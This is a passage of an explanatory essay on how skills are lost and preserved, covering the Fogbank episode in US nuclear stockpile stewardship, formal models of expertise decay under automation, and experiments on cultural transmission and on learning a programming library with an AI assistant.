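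The laboratories have also had to rescue the records of closed factories. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault that contain notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings from the Rocky Flats plant, which made plutonium parts from 1952 to 1989. Los Alamos is now responsible for making such parts again, so its staff are reading these records much as later generations would read the files that nuclear waste programmes write for them, except that some of the people who wrote the Rocky Flats records were still alive to answer questions.

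To pass on knowledge missing from their archives, the laboratories paired new staff with veterans and recorded interviews with people who were leaving. In the 1990s Los Alamos set up an internal school for designers, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, where experienced designers taught classes and trainees completed a research project. Congress went further in 2015 by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to make the laboratories regularly exercise every skill needed to design and produce a weapon, and transfer those skills to a new generation. The program rests on the main point of the uninvention thesis, that people lose an ability they never use.

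Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, when testing was still going on, shows what these measures had to replace. He told Guernica that he spent two years living in three houses with people who worked at the laboratory. He went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and sports teams. He came to see a test as a kind of initiation. A young designer started with small pieces of other people's projects, gradually won the right to propose something, defended it against hostile reviewers, and then waited in Nevada to find out whether it worked.

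In later work he compared three generations of weapons scientists. The first had invented the field and the second had learned it through testing. The third could learn the physics, the programs and the history of past tests, often in more detail than their teachers had, but they never had responsibility for a whole device or saw a test prove them wrong in front of their colleagues. He gathered detailed evidence of how people learned and how they felt about it, but he could not measure whether the younger designers' judgements were any worse. He also did his main fieldwork before the third generation existed.

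### Fogbank

The clearest evidence of lost knowledge comes from production. In the 1980s the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made a classified material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on submarines. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the main facility, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, decided to make Fogbank again to extend the W76's life.

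According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the NNSA knew that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks in the project. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. It planned to open a new facility in March 2005 and allow two years for people to relearn the work. In the meantime, they would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute material.

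All three precautions failed. The new facility, the first Y-12 had built for manufacturing in 30 years, opened about a year late, which halved the time available to relearn the process. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the agency had moved the money to other weapons, and when it resumed the next year, staff did less than they had planned. The agency had dropped the substitute early, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of a previous warhead project had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

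The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *W76 Life Extension Project* (May 2006) warned that the project might miss its schedule and cost targets. In March 2007, staff found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the date for the first refurbished warhead moved from September 2007 to September 2008.

The GAO put the cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problem and $23 million to developing a substitute. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby during the delay, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

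A Los Alamos journal published the technical explanation in 2009 as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and with modern methods they produced a purer material than the original. But the original had worked because of an impurity that its makers never knew mattered, so engineers had to change the new process to put it back.

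Nobody had ever known why a cleaner version of the material would fail, so this was not quite a loss of tacit knowledge. Even the retired workers, who could perhaps have reproduced the old process by habit, could not have explained it. Royal Navy surgeons had likewise used lemon juice to prevent scurvy without knowing why it worked. But unlike the navy, Y-12 found its mistake before it did harm. Its staff could compare the new material with that in the old warheads and test it without a nuclear explosion, so they caught the fault before any refurbished warhead reached a submarine.

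The NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe for Fogbank in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It described the trouble as normal for any complex new production line, but admitted that retirements had complicated the work. The agency said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, and that it had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008.

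Outside critics had their own reasons to play down the loss. When a newspaper reported the delay as a sign of fading expertise, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of technical ability. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complained that supporters of a new warhead had used Fogbank to argue that old warheads could not last, when the programme had only needed to give production some priority.

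Better management could have prevented much of the delay, as critics say, but an experienced team would have depended less on a perfect schedule. The two years of practice were necessary because that team had been lost. The case supports a modest version of the uninvention thesis. A country with money, partial records and samples of the original material recovered a lost process in about eight years, and its engineers now understand the material better than the people who first made it.

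### How the programme judges its people

Every year the directors of the three national weapons laboratories report to the government on whether each type of weapon is safe and reliable and whether they need a nuclear test to resolve a problem. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work. The directors judge their staff only by implication in these assessments, since a director who vouches for a warhead also vouches for the people who examined it.

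The refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which the GAO examined alongside the W76, shows that reviewers can understand a weapon well enough to notice a problem and still be unable to delay production. The NNSA had assumed that components designed with computer modelling would pass their physical tests, so its schedule left no time for failures. Some tests failed, and reviewers from Livermore and the Air Force recommended delaying production to run more, but the agency went ahead to meet its deadline. It later agreed to the extra tests but scheduled them to finish only after all the refurbished bombs were back in service.

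According to the Air Force, its officer responsible for daily supervision lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job and did not tell his superiors that the agency had skipped tests it had agreed to do. They raised the matter only when most of the testing was over. Oversight also needed a competent person on the customer's side, and keeping experts at the laboratories did not provide one.

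Public scrutiny in 2026 has focused on buildings. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) covers a GAO audit published that February, which found that the NNSA had not fully acted on eight of at least 21 earlier recommendations, including one from 2020 to draw up a complete schedule for its plutonium work. A new uranium facility at Y-12 is six years late, so staff will have to run an existing one until 2035, and the plan to do so safely is unfinished.

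Such an audit does not directly measure what the staff can do, but staff cannot practise a process until the building for it exists, as the Fogbank delay showed. Construction delays are much easier to count than a decline in judgement, so auditors and managers risk paying attention mainly to the delays.

### Confidence without a test

The United States had stopped testing once before, from 1958 to 1961. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during those years people came to rely on their computer programs more and to believe them more, especially younger staff as some senior colleagues left. Nothing had happened to justify this added confidence. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that designers had badly underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service.

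This is a recollection by people who valued testing, and the programs it describes were primitive by today's standards. But it covers the only time the laboratories stopped testing, kept working, and later found out how good their judgment had been. The current gap in testing is more than ten times as long.

In 1993, for its fiftieth anniversary, Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the future. One predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. The group also discussed whether a country that could not test should give up its ability to design and certify weapons, and the record contains no objection.

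Stewardship has done better than its gloomiest critics feared, at least on the evidence available without a nuclear explosion. Laboratories have refurbished several types of weapon and recovered a lost material, and their simulations match a large archive of old test results. But designers have spent decades adjusting their programs to fit that archive, so another good match proves little. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that several models could account for the same test result and that any of them might be completely wrong in other circumstances.

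There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much judgement the laboratories would have lost without the mentoring, the school and the experiments, or which of these helped most. The government introduced them together, and the computers improved enormously at the same time.

A return to full testing would not necessarily show how well current designers understand nuclear weapons. If a refurbished warhead worked, that would mostly reflect the skill of the people who designed it before 1992. To assess their successors, the laboratories would have to test a device that the successors had designed or substantially changed, and compare the result with the successors' written predictions from before the test.

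## Formal models of how expertise dies out

The history of the weapons laboratories cannot show which of their measures preserved skill, but researchers can change one condition at a time in a formal model. The results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and they usually depend mostly on one or two of them.

### Copying the best practitioner

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published the best-known model in the journal American Antiquity in 2004. In it, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than their teacher. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies whoever is now the best. The group's average skill changes in each generation by

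Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here Δz̄ is the change in average skill, and N is the number of learners who can copy the same best practitioner. The learners' most common result falls short of that practitioner's skill by α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Henrich drew the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, which explains the constant.

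In the formula, the teacher is the best of N people and is on average β ln N above the mean of their own generation. The learners end up on average α − 0.577β below the teacher. Average skill rises if the teacher's lead is larger than the learners' shortfall.

Setting the change in average skill to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill, N = e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β expresses how hard the skill is to copy. The group needs about 616 learners when the ratio is 7 and about 4,550 when it is 9. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in multiples of β.

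| Learners | α/β = 7 | α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,550 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

At a ratio of 7, each learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the teacher. In a group of 616, there is a 43% chance that at least one will. In most generations the best learner is therefore slightly worse than the teacher, and an occasional large improvement makes up the difference. A smaller group waits longer for that improvement and loses more skill in the meantime.

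Lowering α/β by 1 divides the required group size by about 2.7, so better teaching can make up for a large fall in numbers. Secrecy can make average skill fall even when the number of learners stays the same. Suppose 4,550 people are learning a skill with an α/β of 8, which takes 1,674 learners to maintain. If they can all copy the same best practitioner, average skill rises by 1.0β per generation. If they are split evenly among five companies that share nothing, each company has only 910 learners, and its average skill falls by 0.6β per generation.

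The formula should not be applied too literally to modern professions. It implies that the fifty to seventy good weapon designers counted by MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees could sustain only a skill with a ratio below about 4.5 to 4.8. But the designers also had textbooks, reviewers and nuclear tests to correct them, while the learners in Henrich's model can only copy another person.

### The Tasmanian case

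Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost technologies. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the island had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants and one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, with about two dozen kinds of item. Bone tools and fish bones appear in older archaeological layers but largely disappear between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich thought the islanders had probably also lost cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

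In his account, the sea sharply reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. Simple skills survived or improved, and complex ones decayed until some vanished. Under the formula, even if all 4,000 islanders had been learning the same skill, they could have sustained it only if its ratio was below 8.9.

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in the same journal in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for the way they lived. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on the environment, including the length of the growing season and how often people move camp, rather than on population size. He also objected to how the model represents imitation. Henrich answered that Read had misunderstood the model, which isolates one process without denying that the environment also matters.

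In a broader critique published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size has the predicted effect only under implausible conditions. In many small societies, for instance, children learn mainly from their parents rather than seek out the best practitioner. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the predictions. Henrich and several colleagues responded that the effect can appear even if not every learner copies the best person. They added that the effect depends on how many people exchange information, which can differ greatly from the size of one community.

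That defence is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can now tell who learned from whom 4,000 years ago. Tasmania is also a single case. Some tools that the islanders lacked may have spread on the mainland only after the sea rose, in which case the islanders never lost them. The Tasmanian evidence is therefore compatible with Henrich's explanation but cannot establish it. The dispute does not undermine the more general point that when learners copy imperfectly and improvements are rare, a hard skill needs more learners than an easy one.

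### Who the novices work for

Henrich's learners never run short of opportunities to learn. Later models let machines take over the work through which people used to learn.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a project made up of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. A novice who works for an expert picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and has exactly the same skill as the expert in the next period.

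Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, and they cannot borrow because a lender can neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. The most they can offer is to work for free. When a machine can do the work better, their labour loses its value as payment.

Each project has N tasks and machines do I of them, so each active expert takes on N − I novices. (N is the number of tasks here, not the number of learners as in Henrich's formula.) In the long run, output in each period is (N − I)^θ times output in the period before, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. The best experts each pass their skill to several people, and the least skilled pass theirs to nobody.

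One of Ide's numerical examples shows how automation changes this. At first there are 2.7 tasks, machines do 1 of them, and θ is 0.5. Each active expert employs 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts (1/1.7) can employ every novice, and output grows by 30% per period (1.7^0.5 = 1.30). Then machines take over another 0.5 tasks. Each active expert now needs only 1.2 novices, so employing every novice requires the best 83% of experts (1/1.2). Some novices therefore learn from less skilled experts who previously would not have taught anyone, and growth falls to 10% per period (1.2^0.5 = 1.10).

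Output still jumps by 68% when the machines arrive, because they do the tasks better and more experts are running projects. Compared with a world without the new machines, output is 41% higher after one period, 19% higher after two, about equal after three and 16% lower after four. The discount rate in the example corresponds to ten-year periods, so the benefit would last about thirty years. Every novice has a job throughout, so the damage could be entirely absent from statistics on entry-level employment.

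The best experts may cut training places for novices even when the total loss exceeds the gain. They cannot charge novices for the full future value of the training, so they ignore part of that value when they decide to automate.

The result depends on the assumptions that skill passes only through shared work and that each expert can run only one project. If machines also save experts time, experts can run more projects and may teach more novices in total. Ide finds that this can reverse the result if the machines are much more productive than novices and the remaining human tasks do not use up the time saved. In the model, automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm, and new tasks for novices speed up growth. Ide also raises the possibility that AI could teach novices, which would weaken the central assumption.

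Some evidence supports the idea that early placements matter. Ide cites Oyer, who found that economists who finished their training when jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Ide also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. But nobody has systematically tracked where the displaced juniors went, so the step the model depends on remains unobserved.

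### When shared knowledge is a by-product

Novices in Ide's model want to learn but lose access to good teachers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who could still learn but no longer find it worth the effort.

In the model, general knowledge, such as how a disease works, is separate from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Someone who works hard on a case learns about it and also adds a little to what everybody knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post an explanation that helps many others, but the programmer does the work to fix the bug and gains almost nothing from the post. When the AI in the model gives good advice about particular cases, people make less effort and so add less to general knowledge.

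General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge, its value in the next period follows from

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new learning) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how much the world changes in one period. Suppose Σ² is 1 and X starts at its maximum of 1. If nobody learns anything new, X falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. Nobody has to forget anything for this to happen.

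A complete collapse depends on an assumption about how strongly effort responds to reward. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by an elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%. In the model, knowing one's own case is useless without general knowledge, X, so the return to effort falls as X falls. When X is very small, the return is proportional to the square root of X. The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X², so halving X cuts the required effort to a quarter.

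With an elasticity of 2, halving X halves the effort people make, which is still more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, halving X cuts effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge declines. The threshold between the two cases is an elasticity of 4. Above it, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can stay in a good state only while the AI's accuracy stays below a certain level. Past that level, knowledge declines to zero from any starting point. Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate AI still leaves society with less general knowledge.

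Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards make effort less responsive to incentives. For example, a rule that doctors must train for a minimum number of years maintains some learning even when the immediate reward for it has gone. They also find that better pooling of what people learn always helps. More controversially, they propose making AI advice deliberately less precise.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. It also describes the proposed limit on AI's accuracy as politically unworkable. It notes a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. That decline supports the model's first step, in which people who get help from AI contribute less in public,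 but gives little indication of whether a collapse would follow.

The objection about general knowledge is serious, since AI has already contributed to discoveries such as new protein designs, an example Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention. In an extension of their model, AI supplies some general knowledge, and the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. This only partly removes the worry about oversight, because a society could have plenty of AI-generated knowledge and still have few people who had made the effort to understand it.

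Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes the model for having no overlapping generations. Each group makes one decision about effort and is then replaced, so no older people remain to teach the next group. Robbins argues that adding grandmothers, an idea from evolutionary anthropology, would change the model's stability results. Older people who learned before AI could certainly slow the decline, but whether they could stop it depends on who replaces them. Ide's model has overlapping generations and still produces a slowdown.

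### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

In both economic models, some people ignore how their choices harm others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a September 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, shows that skill can decline even in an organization that takes every loss into account.

In the model, an organization has to detect a specified kind of error. It has three sources of evidence: basic checks that need no special training, human expertise, and an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The chance of detection rises with the total evidence from all three, but each additional unit helps less than the one before, at least over the range that matters here.

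The paper's illustration assumes that basic checks provide 0.25 units of evidence and that reviewers may raise a false alarm on 5% of sound work. For an organization with no human expertise, adding one unit raises detection, by the paper's formula, from 12.6% to 29.9% without a checker, from 47.5% to 58.9% with a weak checker that adds 2.25 units, and from 99.1% to 99.4% with a strong one that adds 16. Training costs the same in all three cases, so an organization with a strong checker has little reason to pay for it.

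The authors then calculated how much expertise an organization would keep to minimize the total cost of training, practice and undetected errors. The checker works 80% of the time on average, in long spells. The table gives the results after a long uninterrupted spell.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human expertise (units) | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
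|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

"Routine work kept for practice" is the share of the available practice that the organization retains. With the strong checker, the organization keeps none and relies on a little separate training. When the checker first fails, the organization's staff miss 78.5% of errors, not much better than the 87.4% that people without special training would miss. The organization starts rebuilding at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

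The choice is defensible because, over a long history that includes the interruptions, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether an error during an interruption could do exceptional harm. An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less expertise. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

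The length of interruptions also matters. If the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time but each period's state is independent of the last, a first unit of expertise is worth the same whether or not the checker is working today. If working and failed states each last for long spells, that unit is worth less than half as much while the checker is working as it is during a failure. An organization therefore has the least incentive to train while the checker is working, before a failure makes the skill necessary.

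An organization can instead require that its staff always be able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker. This costs nothing extra with the weak or intermediate checker, because organizations using them already keep enough skill, but it raises total costs by about 15% with the strong checker. A cheaper emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the share of errors detected at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, although staff would also hold up much more sound work.

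The central result depends on people adding information while the checker works. If their skill mattered only during failures, improving the working checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. The result can also fail if experts are better than novices at using the checker, since a better checker would then make expertise more valuable. The costs, the rate of forgetting and the pattern of failures are illustrative and were not estimated from any real organization.

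### How much skill to hold in reserve

The most practical part of the paper doesn't depend on those choices about costs. It covers how much skill an organization must already have when its checker fails, assuming new training takes time to work.

Suppose the organization needs 1 unit of skill to detect enough errors, loses 10% of its skill each period, and starts training only when the checker fails. The training first helps four periods later, so staff have to make the present decision and the next three with the skill they already have.

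| | At the failure | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with 1 unit | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Starting with 1.372 units | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

An organization that starts with exactly the skill it needs falls short at the next decision. If it loses 10% of its skill each period and training takes four periods to help, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times the skill it needs. The exponent is three because the first decision comes before any loss. In general, the starting stock must be at least K/q^(L−1), where K is the skill required, q the share that survives each period, and L the number of periods before training helps.

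The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. The weapon designers took five to ten years to train. If a group like theirs lost a hypothetical 10% of its skill each year, it would need to start with 1.52 times the minimum stock for a five-year delay (1/0.9⁴) and 2.58 times for a ten-year delay (1/0.9⁹). Real groups lose skill both when people forget and when they leave.

People already in training reduce the reserve an organization needs. If a group starts with 1 unit and would fall to 0.9 after one period, enough trainees finishing each period to add 0.1 units will keep it at 1 with no extra reserve. A steady supply of trainees can therefore replace a large reserve of idle experts. An organization that stops hiring juniors because the checker works well loses its trainees and the protection they would have given it during a failure. An organization also needs a smaller reserve if its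 staff regain skill by checking manually during the failure, or if it can safely postpone decisions until help arrives.

### Simulating mandatory practice

A practice floor, a rule that people must do part of the work themselves, would prevent some of this loss. Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated such a rule in *The enrichment paradox*. The title adapts the ecological idea that enriching the food supply can destabilize a population of predators and prey. In their model, better AI leads people to hand over more work and lose the ability to do it.

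Human capability H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In this equation, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. In a second equation, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating.

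Each of the 50 runs simulated 100 people for 200 steps. The people began with an average capability of about 0.8, and the AI's was 0.9. The AI broke down 5% of the time, which forced everyone to practise a little.

| Mandatory practice | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% of tasks | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasize that a rule requiring 20% practice preserves 92% more capability than no rule (0.305 versus 0.159). The 92% is easy to misread as the share of original skill preserved, but people in that simulation lost more than half of what they started with. Only 40% practice kept their capability above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient.

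These figures depend heavily on the chosen rates of learning and forgetting. According to the equation, ignoring its small constant, people with little skill improve only if they do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves, including tasks that the AI cannot do. This threshold is 37.5% with the paper's baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, and ranges from 17% to 67% across the forgetting rates that the researchers tested, 0.01 to 0.10. They also tested making AI unavailable 20% of the time, which has much the same effect as mandatory practice. Final capability was then between 1.2 and 11 times as high as with perfectly reliable AI, depending on the speed of forgetting and how much of the work AI could do.

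Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to data on students, doctors, satellite navigation users and pilots. But in each field they used one measured decline to set one number, so the model was bound to match. They also fitted the equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit was close, but they measured delegation by how many people used the internet. They acknowledge that these data cannot establish a cause, and that the sudden collapse they predict when AI reaches about 0.85 is a hypothesis from the model and has not been observed.

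The paper's claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. The supplement states that people who start with no capability and stop using AI would need about 2,000 units of time to reach a capability of 0.5. Solving the paper's equation with the stated values gives about 92, less than half the length of one simulation. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, much closer to 92. Recovery would be slow, but the equation does not support the paper's suggestion that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo.

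The simulation shows that practice and forgetting can balance at very different levels, but it does not justify choosing 20% for any real profession. A regulator would first have to measure how fast people in that profession learn and forget.

### Which parts have been tested

In all five models, skill or shared knowledge declines unless people keep learning. In the four that include machines, automation can reduce that learning while improving the work done today, so good current performance is poor evidence that the skill will last. The models imply different remedies because they involve different shortages, whether of learners, access to the best experts, reasons to make an effort, or practice. For example, holding companies liable for errors would address only part of the problem described in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, where the organization already pays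 for all the harm and still lets its expertise decline.

Researchers have tested Henrich's model more than the others, with mixed results. In a 2010 study of ten island societies in Oceania, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found no such relationship among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits varied with the risk of running out of food. Psychologists have also tested the model in laboratory experiments by varying the size of groups.

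The evidence for the four newer models bears only on individual parts of them. Hiring data fit the first step of Ide's argument, and the decline of Stack Overflow fits the first step of Acemoglu and colleagues'. Measurements in colonoscopy and aviation suggest that people's unaided performance can weaken when they work with automation, but do not show why. Nobody has yet observed the slower spread of expertise, the collapse of general knowledge or the sudden threshold that these models predict.

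Gan and Gan's model would be the easiest to test. They propose that an organization give a checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test everyone without it, using work in which researchers have planted errors. The tests would have to be large, because even one with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures skill only to within about 0.8 units, and the organization with the intermediate checker would lose only 0.37 units in a period without practice. If unaided detection held steady although people practised less, the skill loss that the model assumes would be too weak to matter in that job. If detection fell, the organization could give replacement training to a random selection of teams to see whether the training prevented the loss.

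## Experiments on handing skills on and on learning with AI

Researchers can test parts of these models in a laboratory, where a "generation" lasts minutes and each person learns from whoever came before. They can also randomly assign people to learn with or without AI and then test everyone unaided. These experiments are far too short to show a profession losing a skill, but unlike the historical cases, they can establish causes.

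### One teacher or five

Henrich's model predicts that a difficult skill is more likely to survive when learners have more people to copy. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a computer game. They showed players how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Over a series of attempts, players chose which object to make and could study what others in their group had done. Larger groups lost less of the original lesson, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep making both objects. Each group kept the same members throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of group size but not the effect of replacing old members with new ones.

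In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran two experiments in which new learners replaced the previous ones each generation. In the first, students had to reproduce a picture with an unfamiliar image-editing program and then leave instructions for the next generation. Each learner could consult either one predecessor or five. Over ten generations, learners with five teachers improved, while those with one didn't. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of knots. Skill declined over the generations that followed, and it did so faster when learners had only one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers was better than everyone with one.

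The knot experiment is the closer parallel to weapons design or code review, because the aim was to keep an existing skill. Even five teachers only slowed the loss of that skill. In 2010, however, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no advantage in watching more predecessors build paper aeroplanes. That may be because one example is enough to copy a paper aeroplane, and in Henrich's model numbers matter most for skills that are hard to copy.

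### A better wheel and no better understanding

These experiments measured only performance. In 2019 Derex and a different group of colleagues also measured understanding. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each participant had five attempts to find a fast arrangement of the weights among 20,736 possibilities, then left their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds for the next person. There were 14 chains of five people, all students at French universities.

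Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. It spins more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it starts better when its centre of mass is towards the upper right. After their five attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would go faster, or whether they would tie. Somebody guessing at random would get 3.3 right on average.

The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, about 70% of the improvement that was physically possible. People's understanding of why the wheels worked improved little or not at all. Their average test score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, though the data were compatible with anything from a loss of a third of a point per generation to a gain of a quarter of a point.

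In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, 32 received one that covered a single principle, and 18 received something irrelevant. Those who inherited one principle understood it better than people with no theory did, but understood the other principle worse. The theory seems to have narrowed what they tried. Someone who had read that the weights should be close in and balanced built mostly balanced wheels, and so rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do. Naval doctors who inherited the idea that acidity cured scurvy had a similar problem, with worse consequences.

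Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports the anthropologist Olivier Morin's objection that imperfect understanding is still some understanding. Participants did not place the weights at random, and they avoided plainly bad arrangements. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours the view that technology improves mainly through accumulated copying.

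A more important limit for institutions is that participants had little reason to understand the wheel. They learned about the test only after they finished building, and most of their pay depended on the wheel's speed. They never met, and each theory was limited to 340 characters. The experiment is therefore not evidence that teaching people why something works is futile. But it does show that when an organisation rewards only results, those results can keep improving without anyone understanding more, and its performance figures will not show that understanding has stalled.

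### Learning a programming library

A programmer who approves AI-written code can likewise end up with something that works and a poor idea of why. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on how this might happen. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls them mostly junior in its summary of the study.

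Everyone did a short warm-up without AI and then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required the Trio library. All participants could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat $150. Afterwards, participants took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read code and find errors, all of which a person needs to check a machine's work.

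People who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, but their raw figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percentage points. Their reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that using the assistant lowered scores, but not by how much.

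People with the assistant were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

The largest gap was in the questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while working, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing these errors themselves. If so, novices are learning during some of the time they seem to waste.

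The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
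| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, close to the score of those who had no assistant. Their ways of working seem to have preserved learning, but there is little sign that they improved on working without an assistant. The people who had the assistant write everything scored 39%, while the two who did nearly the same but then questioned it about the code scored 86%. Two people are far too few to base a training policy on. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. Finding out would require a new experiment that randomly assigned people to these ways of working.

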